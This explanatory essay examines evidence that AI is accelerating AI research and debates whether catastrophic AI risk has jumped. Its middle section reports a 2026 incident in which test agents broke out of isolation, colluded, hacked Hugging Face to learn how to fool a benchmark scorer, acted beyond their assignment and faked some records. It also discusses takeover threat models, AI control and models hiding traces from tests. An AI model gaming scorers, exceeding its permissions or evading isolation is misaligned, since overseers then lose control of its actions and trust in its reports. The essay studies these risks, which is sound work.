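Most early evidence on whether AI caused the speed-up came from asking staff, which is a poor method. In a survey published in May 2026, technical workers thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast, but METR, which ran the survey, gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures. The same month, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions Anthropic's figure of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the figure would mean that the company gained as much from AI as from having every technical employee work four hours in each hour, meetings included, which the piece calls very unlikely.

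Output data are slightly better evidence. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. His result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

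METR investigated Anthropic from inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

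METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

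The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which bear directly on how much of the acceleration AI caused. The measurement of the speed-up is public, but readers must rely mostly on METR's judgement about its cause.

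An episode from August shows why an outside reader was still useful. Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in a private version of the report was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that private version.

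Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in pace, but he thinks this reading fails once the unreleased models that METR plotted are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. But a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits about as well as METR's trend line, which bends once. Part of what METR counts as faster progress could therefore be a one-off gain.

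The alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. nostalgebraist (2024) argued this in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. If Anthropic's speed-up were something new on top of OpenAI's, progress in the best score across all companies should have sped up twice, and it has not. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning training a year late.

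METR's figures lend this some support. The acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Pure catching up would leave the industry's rate unchanged, so even 1.4 suggests some new acceleration, as does Fable 5.2's position above Epoch's line. But nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic had been progressing slightly faster than OpenAI even before either bend, which could explain how it overtook OpenAI without help from AI researchers. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

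A similar dispute about OpenAI arose later in November, after METR published an analysis of a sudden improvement in how well the company's models predict text. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposed an ordinary cause: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this part of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and spare computing power at once. Catching up in this way looks like an acceleration, but the gains soon run out.

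### How faster research could feed on itself

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems speed up the building of their successors, and those successors speed up AI development further. Anthropic describes its progress towards this as a series of stages. At first people wrote all the code, then chatbots supplied snippets, then agents edited whole files, and now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic has not reached the stage it calls "closing the loop", in which models would build and train other models themselves.

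A tool that made research twice as fast and never improved would produce a change of slope and nothing more. Progress curves upwards only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. Let T be the time the first gain takes, s the factor by which each gain speeds up research, and d the factor by which each gain makes the next one harder. Then:

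time for the nth gain = T × (d/s)^(n−1)

Suppose the first gain takes twelve months, each gain doubles the speed of research, and each new gain is one and a half times as hard as the last. The next three gains take nine months, just under seven, and about five. On paper, any number of gains would fit into four years. If each gain is instead twice as hard as the last, every one takes twelve months and progress stays steady. If each is three times as hard, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven.

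Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks AI must already be speeding up researchers a lot. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each supplied half of past growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the combined rate. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

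Better algorithms also need experiments, which take computing power of their own. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With compute unchanged, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need more and more help from AI just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a tenfold speed-up of labour, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report. Such reports have been unreliable, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems.

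By the same reasoning, fixed experimental compute would slow the process down, since a hundredfold increase in labour would then raise the rate of discovery only tenfold. Human review can also become a bottleneck. Anthropic warned in its June report on AI-assisted research that engineers may be unable to check code as fast as Claude writes it, according to a Chinese summary in 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026). In the slowest of the report's three scenarios, growth levels off because models never acquire the judgement of the best researchers, or because chips and electricity run short. METR's tests of judgement are relevant to the first of these causes, since choosing which experiment to run is closer to designing a useful evaluation than to fixing a bug.

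Money is another limit. According to dprkay, the OpenAI researchers who use AI most doubled their spending on it between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day each. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, it can't double many more times. New models also take time to have their full effect, because training a successor takes months and researchers need to learn how to use the tools.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

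In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of runaway AI progress that they compare their forecasts with. They now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer. If METR is right, they had underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress. But forecasts that change this much because of one heavily redacted report are not a secure basis for predicting the next year.

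### Jump, bend or threshold

The public evidence on general capability most strongly supports a change in the rate of improvement in 2024. The case for a later change, in 2025 or 2026, is good for Anthropic's models but uncertain for the field as a whole.

| Measurement | Best-supported kind of step change | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, 2023 to mid-2026 | Change of slope in 2024, from 6 to 14 points a year | The gains may be concentrated in programming and mathematics |
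| Epoch's score for Fable 5.2 | A jump of about five months or a new change of slope | One score, at the edge of the expected range |
| METR's time horizons | Change of slope, from a doubling every 7 months to one every 3.6 | Real research tasks show much shorter horizons |
| Anthropic's index in April 2026 | A jump of about five months at Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview may owe its lead to its size |
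| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models to October 2026 | Change of slope, possibly with a jump | Anthropic may have been catching up, and the best evidence is secret |

These measurements can't show a threshold effect on their own, because they track capability, not its consequences. The closest example of such an effect is the share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes. In February 2025, before the company began testing its programming agent Claude Code, that share was below 10%. By May 2026 it was above 80%, according to 智东西's summary. Over roughly the same period, the record score on Epoch's index rose from 143 to 162, roughly in line with the trend. Some of the change in Claude's share came from having a convenient new tool. But programmers will rarely use an agent if they must rewrite most of what it produces, and once it is right often enough, they may hand over nearly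 everything.

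## Whether a gain in capability is a jump in catastrophic risk

Harm can jump while capability rises steadily, much as Anthropic's use of Claude for coding jumped. Harm can also lag far behind capability, because the damage a model does depends on who uses it, what they attack and who defends the target.

### From capability to harm

For one kind of attack or accident, the expected harm in a year is roughly

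expected harm = A × p × (1 − s) × D

where A is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody stopped it, s is the share of those otherwise successful attempts that safeguards or defences stop, and D is the average damage from a success.

The numbers in this example are invented. Without defences, 2% of extortion attacks on hospitals would succeed. Defences stop half of those, and in each attack that succeeds the hospital pays the attackers $1 million, so an average attempt earns $10,000. With this year's best model, an attempt takes $32,000 worth of skilled labour, so only ten reckless gangs try it, and the expected loss is $100,000. Suppose the labour cost halves every year. Next year it is $16,000, which is still more than an average attempt earns, so attempts and losses barely change. The year after that it is $8,000, criminals make 5,000 attempts, and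 the expected loss is $50 million. Expected losses rose five-hundredfold in one year, although the models improved at the same rate throughout.

Now suppose that a model far ahead of the trend raises the success rate from 2% to 20%. Its developer gives it first to hospitals' security staff, who use it to find and repair weaknesses. Defences then stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, up from 50%. When the ten gangs later get the model, they make ten attempts, each with a 20% chance of success before accounting for defences, which now let through only 5% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected loss is still $100,000, despite a tenfold gain in capability. Anthropic was hoping for something like this when it shared Mythos Preview only with invited partners.

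Averages are less useful when a single success would be a catastrophe. If each run of an agent has a chance q of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe in A runs is

1 − (1 − q)^A

If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand runs carry a risk of 0.1% and a million carry a risk of 63%. A company can therefore greatly raise the risk by running the same model more often. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is a poor assumption for agents that can communicate.

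Loss of control can happen without a criminal, so here an "attempt" is any run in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes. A therefore depends on both the number of runs and how often the system misbehaves. A very capable model that almost never misbehaves may be safer than a weaker one that often does.

### The alarm of 2023

GPT-4 led to the first widespread claim that catastrophic risk had jumped. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, writes that this was arguably the first time people worried about a takeover by existing AI systems.

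Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away, but no longer did. Comparisons with the brain had changed his mind. A brain has about 100 trillion connections and, by his estimate, a large language model had at most one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. This suggested to him that the model's way of learning might be better than the brain's. He also pointed out that copies of a model can each learn something different and share it directly, whereas people have to teach each other slowly.

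Bengio signed the pause letter that March. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century. He now thought it could come within two decades, possibly within a few years.

Both men were revising their estimates of when dangerous AI would arrive. If it is coming sooner, the risk over the next twenty years is higher and there is less time to prepare, so they had good reason to speak up. But their new estimates did not imply that GPT-4 was itself dangerous, and little in the formula for expected harm had changed by the spring of 2023.

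Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, took up the question of whether the models of the time could take over the world. His simplified model is

R = P_T × P_K

where P_T is the probability that AI systems could take over and P_K is the probability of a catastrophe if they could. P_T depends on at least six abilities, which Baum takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: improving their own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology and doing profitable work. P_K depends on a seventh characteristic, dangerous goals. Baum warns that the seven may be neither necessary nor sufficient, and he does not calculate a figure for R.

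Baum found traces of all six abilities but large gaps in most of them, and planning was the weakest. When researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with their words reversed, as "Alice likes Bob" does, it produced one that reversed to "Survive to both need we". Models were useful tools for human hackers, but he thought they would need additional abilities to carry out hacking operations by themselves. He concluded that the chance these models could take over was low, "perhaps very low".

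He did not put the risk at zero, because the models might have had abilities that nobody had noticed, or been hiding some, and nobody knows exactly what a takeover would require. He was less sure about later models, because experts disagreed about how far deep learning, the underlying method, could go. He advised watching the seven characteristics and preparing to regulate more aggressively if warning signs appeared. He said it would be much more concerning if language models were doing most of the cutting-edge work on language models, and that the kind of hacking that matters for takeover is hacking by AI systems in pursuit of their own goals.

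### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit known software flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident that followed mainly to an unreleased research model similar in scale to the company's public GPT-5.6 Sol.

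Some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

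METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because most already had the codes that counted as proof of success, and the extra check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

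In the formula's terms, the agents made very many attempts, had several serious successes and, for a time, met hardly any effective defence. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the forbidden communication in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant it was. They rebuilt the affected system, and agents were exchanging messages on it again by 8 July. OpenAI stopped the runs after an alert on 19 July. By then the agents had taken some private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

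The damage was small. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The incident was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents and locked away the research model.

There is little evidence that the agents had any wider ambition. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators under the same title. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, but these were small tests and easy to spot. The investigation covered less than a week of activity and did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

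The agents helped each other a great deal, which is the most important finding about how capability leads to harm. When one agent discovered a way in, hundreds could use it within hours, so their chances of success were not independent. Adding up the risk from each agent alone would have greatly underestimated the total risk.

Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that the real danger is inadequate safeguards, and that calling the agents a civilisation or a conspiracy, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did, distracts from OpenAI's failures. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts more weight on training, arguing that a model rewarded for succeeding at tasks will try to succeed in ways its developers didn't intend. Both can be right, since better isolation would have prevented the attack and a better-behaved model would not have attempted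 it. Olson's warning about language is reasonable, but the size of the risk depends on what agents do, whether or not they want anything in the human sense.

Four of Baum's seven characteristics look different after the incident and the other events of 2026.

| Characteristic | Baum's assessment in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Worked only in narrow domains | AI is probably speeding up model development at Anthropic, but people still direct the work |
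| Strategic planning | Failed at simple planning tasks | Agents divided up work and coordinated it for days, though they often got in each other's way |
| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Agents broke into another company's servers without being told to |
| Dangerous goals | Uncertain | Agents pursued a passing score by forbidden means, with little sign of wider aims |

These are warning signs by Baum's own standard, and they make it hard to deny that P_T is higher. They don't show how much higher it is, or whether it is still very low.

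### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei thinks AI models have changed enough since 2023 to justify a pause, which he once rejected. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers would have learned little from the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he considers them an almost endless source of insight.

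This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for the other purposes a pause might have served. Amodei writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and that was also true in 2023. The outside inspectors and common standards he now wants would have been useful already if governments had started setting them up then.

He then argues that AI now speeds up its own development, so its capability could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Citing the Hugging Face incident, he says a more capable swarm with the same misalignment, meaning the same tendency to act against its developers' wishes, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If AI then became still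 more powerful without guardrails, the damage would keep growing.

He also does not accept that this was one company's mistake. Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Amodei concludes that if companies spent even one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels, it could greatly reduce the risk.

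In terms of the formula, the argument is that p and D will rise quickly while A and s stay about where they were in July. The assumption about A and s is the weak point, because OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its agents and put more computing power into monitoring them, and what happened was public enough for other companies to learn from it. If these measures work, a more capable swarm will also face better defences. Amodei also gives no calculation for his forecast of six to twelve months. That window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right, and if companies act on his warning, we may never know.

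The scenario is also catastrophic rather than existential, because people could recover from a botnet that crippled hospitals and banks around the world. Permanent disempowerment would require a further step, and readers disagree about how well the incident supports it. An article on Redwood Research's blog argued that the kind of misalignment behind the attack is on course to be present when AI systems start improving themselves. One reader agreed that a system without any hidden long-term plan could do severe harm, but objected to the leap from this incident to an eventual takeover.

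In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train models, how well they test safeguards, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes laws built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

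He thinks capability has reached the point where bad choices could be catastrophic, but that the risk could still be very small if people choose well. This makes his position harder to describe as a simple claim that risk has jumped.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people's choices determine the risk, but they focus much less on the model itself. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

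Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that a long causal chain lies between a gain in capability and its effect on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and each stage before and during deployment gives companies, institutions and governments a chance to intervene. A hospital, for instance, can decide whether to buy a system, what it may do without a doctor's approval, and when to switch it off. The speed of technical progress therefore matters less than most people in the debate assume. They add that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

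Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability has been a bad guide to harm. Many people predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which they say had not happened by September 2025. Hardly anyone predicted how many people would form attachments to AI companions, or how much flattering chatbots would harm some of their users. This record is a strong reason to doubt anyone who infers a level of danger directly from a benchmark, but it is less reassuring about harms that require only one successful attempt.

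The Hugging Face incident is a problem for the theory. An unreleased model caused the harm during testing, before any of the deployment decisions that were supposed to protect against it. Giving an agent tools and a network connection could itself count as a kind of deployment, but then most of the chances to intervene are inside a single company, where regulators, customers and the public have no access to them.

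Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede much of this. They write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity, because its abilities are so uneven. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence there, and want urgent action.

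They do not concede that rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves. They think people should identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They would put extra money into *AI control*, which means limiting the harm a misbehaving agent can do, before alignment. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the July attack and that the company had not used them. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

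Kapoor and Narayanan also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, under which dangerous behaviour always appears first in a weak and clumsy form, giving society a chance to respond before it becomes deadly. When the July agents' behaviour became public, they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the reaction was fierce. The timing partly supports the hypothesis. The public heard about the attack within days, but OpenAI had missed the significance of earlier signs for about six weeks, and nothing guarantees that the next agents will be as clumsy.

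The pair have become more specific about what would change their minds. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can perform every well-defined task, because someone still has to decide what the tasks are and connect them. In a note that September, he called this bottleneck essential for staying in control and warned that full recursive self-improvement could break the balance. He thinks regulating that closed loop makes more sense than regulating the amount of computing power or "superintelligence". Amodei's proposed speed limit also targets recursive self-improvement, although he and Narayanan disagree about how close it is.

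By 10 November the group had founded a research organisation, STABL, to study these bottlenecks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want to make society more *resilient*, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, and call this the most neglected defence. In terms of the formula, they would rather raise s and lower D everywhere than rely on developers to keep p down.

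### The February assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* falls between Amodei's alarm and the view of Narayanan and Kapoor. In February 2026, it found only early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but much has happened since then.

The report's account of capabilities is already dated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's latest time horizons are far longer, although they use a looser standard of a 50% success rate. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that leading systems had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. In July, agents worked on a joint project for days despite many failed attempts, and got further than any of them could have alone.

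Other findings look better supported now than they did then. Bengio and colleagues warned that safety testing before release had become harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. The July agents studied a published paper about their test to fool its scorer. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The incident provided evidence while causing little damage.

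Its central judgement still holds in a narrow sense. OpenAI could still stop its agents, so no system has yet shown the abilities that an irreversible loss of control would require. But the phrase "early signs" is now too mild for agents that escaped their isolation, regained access after OpenAI shut them out, and attacked two companies. Someone who relied on the February wording in December would underestimate the risk.

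### Advocates who were not surprised

Some of the people who fear AI the most deny that the risk has jumped. They expected AI to develop roughly this way, and the events of 2026 have confirmed their expectations. Theoretical warnings about machines that outsmart people go back at least to 1965, and researchers have argued since 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut off.

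According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, sceptics used to dismiss such arguments by saying that they required someone to "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power, or scale AI up a thousand times. Companies then did these things by ordinary means. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". They also say that his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction, and that he admitted it. His record is evidence that AI's capabilities are predictable and that their consequences are much less so.

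The same event can shock one person and leave another unmoved, even when both reason correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate is 90% sure that capable agents tend to break out of their restrictions, and a sceptic is 10% sure. Both think an incident like the one in July has an 80% chance of happening by 2026 if agents have this tendency, and a 20% chance if they don't. The incident should then raise the advocate's estimate from 90% to 97% and the sceptic's from 10% to 31%.

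But an advocate who wasn't surprised by recent models can still believe that risk has jumped. Their estimate of the risk over the whole century may stay the same for years while the risk over the next twelve months rises steeply, as they expected. Someone who always expected agents to become dangerous around 2026 should think that 2027 is riskier than 2023. People who argue about whether risk has "gone up" often confuse the two, and the twelve-month risk is the one that matters for deciding how quickly to act.

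One of the investigators of the July attack, who works full-time on the dangers of AI, was surprised by it and had not expected the danger to look quite like this. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one.

### The premises in dispute

Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about the direction of AI with a claim about its speed and scale. Most people in this debate now agree on the direction. Amodei, Kapoor and Narayanan all expect agents to become more capable, think the July attack exposed a real problem of control, and want outside pressure on AI companies. They disagree about the steps between a more capable model and a catastrophe.

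One question is whether control can keep pace with capability. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic, since known methods would have been enough in July. But one of the richest AI companies in the world had those methods available and didn't use them. This is more encouraging for engineers than for people who have to rely on companies to use such methods, and it supports the demand for inspections whichever side is right about the technology.

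People also disagree about whether serious failures will give warning. The July agents were easy to notice, so the evidence so far supports the continuity hypothesis. But there is no obvious reason to expect models' ability to hide their traces to improve more slowly than their other skills. If models become better at recognising tests and covering up what they do, the public record of small, clumsy incidents will become a less reliable guide while the possible damage grows.

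A third disagreement is about the limits outside the AI system. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. This convincingly explains why benefits arrive slowly, but harms don't always face the same delays. A new drug needs regulators' approval and doctors' trust, while an attacker needs no one's permission to attack a hospital's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to saying this when they single out cyberattacks as something agents can carry out autonomously. Their argument is much stronger for harms that need laboratories, factories or armies.

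The last question is how much depends on recursive self-improvement. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on it, and the July attack gives him some support because it happened without any such loop. Amodei considers the next year so dangerous because the loop shortens the time left to improve defences. Narayanan agrees that a fully closed loop would fall outside his framework, but thinks AI is nowhere near one. He and his colleagues have begun to test this by having leading agents do open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. The group plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

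## How x-risk advocates rank harms

Amodei and Narayanan disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but probability alone isn't enough to decide what to work on first. X-risk advocates usually weigh a harm's scale, its probability, whether people could recover from it, how soon it might come, how many people are already working on it, and how much further work would help.

### The criteria

The most explicit ranking comes from a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as they can. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a problem's priority is the product of three quantities:

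priority = scale × neglectedness × solvability

Scale is the amount of harm at stake, neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now, and solvability is how much of the problem extra effort would remove. Because the three scores are multiplied together, a problem that scores close to zero on any one ranks low, even if it scores high on the other two.

When x-risk advocates judge the scale of a harm, they give less weight to one that may never happen and more weight to one that is permanent. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war kills only about 1% more of the people alive today, but it also prevents all later generations from existing.

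Urgency mostly affects when to act. Someone who expects dangerous AI in five years can't wait for better evidence the way someone who expects it in fifty can.

Neglectedness is the criterion most likely to mislead a reader of the ranking. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI, and that only tens work directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. One more person usually makes more difference in a field of thirty than in a field of thirty thousand, so neglected problems rank higher. In the notes to its current list, the group admits that if working on its top problems were common sense, it would have to move them down. The list therefore shows where the group thinks another person would do the most good, rather than how dangerous each problem is. Unemployment could be a huge problem and still rank low because thousands of economists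 and officials already study it. The group also doesn't put job loss first because it thinks much stranger consequences of AI could arrive well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk.

### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals use AI to bring down a country's power grid in winter, and that the attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

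0.5 × 100,000 = 50,000

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so its expected death toll is higher whenever its probability is above

50,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 160,000

If someone puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, the expected death toll is 8 million. That is 160 times the expected toll of the grid attack, even though the attack is 500 times as likely. This calculation leaves out future generations.

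The comparison favors ranking extinction higher because it counts only a single attack. If the same threat recurred every year for thirty years, the expected deaths would be 1.5 million and the break-even probability of extinction would rise to about 1 in 5,300. Counting only deaths also gives discrimination and loss of privacy a score of zero, unless someone decides how many deaths each is equivalent to.

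### Guesses about doom

People in the field often give a *p(doom)*, their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several in September 2026. Yampolskiy's was 99.99%, Elon Musk's about 20%, Amodei's 10% to 25% and Hinton's 10% to 20%. LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Some of these figures are for extinction alone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates also cover different periods. Hinton's is for the next thirty years, while Coxon's 10% is for the next ten. If the risk stayed at Coxon's level for three decades, it would add up to 27%, so although the two numbers look alike, Coxon is a good deal more worried than Hinton.

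Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a probability of extinction is "really just making a wild guess". Weather forecasters can check their 10% forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way.

This matters less to the ranking than one might expect, because a 5% chance of extinction is 8,000 times the break-even probability in the example. The guess could be a thousand times too high and extinction would still come first. That is a good answer to someone who thinks the true figure is 1% rather than 10%, but a poor one to someone who thinks the figure has no basis, since a guess without evidence could be wrong by any factor. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that existential risk gets media hype out of proportion to its likelihood.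 Peter Slattery, a researcher at MIT, took the danger more seriously but saw "a lot of uncertainty" about whether AI could keep improving itself.

The exact probability of catastrophe matters much more for deciding what to give up to prevent it than for ranking it against other harms. It would top the list at either 1% or 50%, but far more people would shut down an industry over a 50% risk.

### Whether effort changes the odds

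A large risk deserves little effort if nobody can reduce it. To compare two projects, one needs

expected lives saved = deaths × reduction in probability

Suppose a security programme would cut the chance of the grid attack from 50% to 25%, saving 25,000 lives in expectation. To match that, a project would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 320,000. Nobody could measure such a small change, and the project might even raise the risk. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, warns that safety research can add to the danger by making AI generally more capable.

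80,000 Hours equates a 1% reduction in the chance of extinction with saving about 80 million lives. This is right only for a drop of a full percentage point, such as from 5% to 4%. Cutting a 5% risk by 1% of its size, to 4.95%, saves 4 million lives in expectation. Either figure is far more than almost any other career could achieve, but only if the work reduces the risk. The group thinks many current research projects will probably help at least a little. It concedes that progress is much harder to see than in global health, where about $3,000 given to a good charity saves a child's life. It says its willingness to back work with such uncertain effects is among the most controversial reasons for its ranking.

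### Tiny chances and enormous numbers

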